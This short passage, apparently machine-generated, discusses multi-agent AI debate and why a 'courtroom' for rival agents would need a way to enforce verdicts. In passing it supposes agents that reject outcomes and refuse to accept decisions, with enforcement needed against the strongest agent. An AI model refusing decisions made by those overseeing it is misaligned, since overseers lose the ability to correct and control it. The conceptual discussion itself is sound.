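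A debate inside one model is evidence that different viewpoints improve reasoning, but the participants share the same hardware and the same reward, so none of them has anything to gain by rejecting the outcome. A courtroom for rival agents would need a way to enforce its verdicts as well as well-defined roles. A team's sole owner can replace an agent that won't accept a decision, but rival agents would have to enforce the verdict themselves, and might have to enforce it against the strongest of them.
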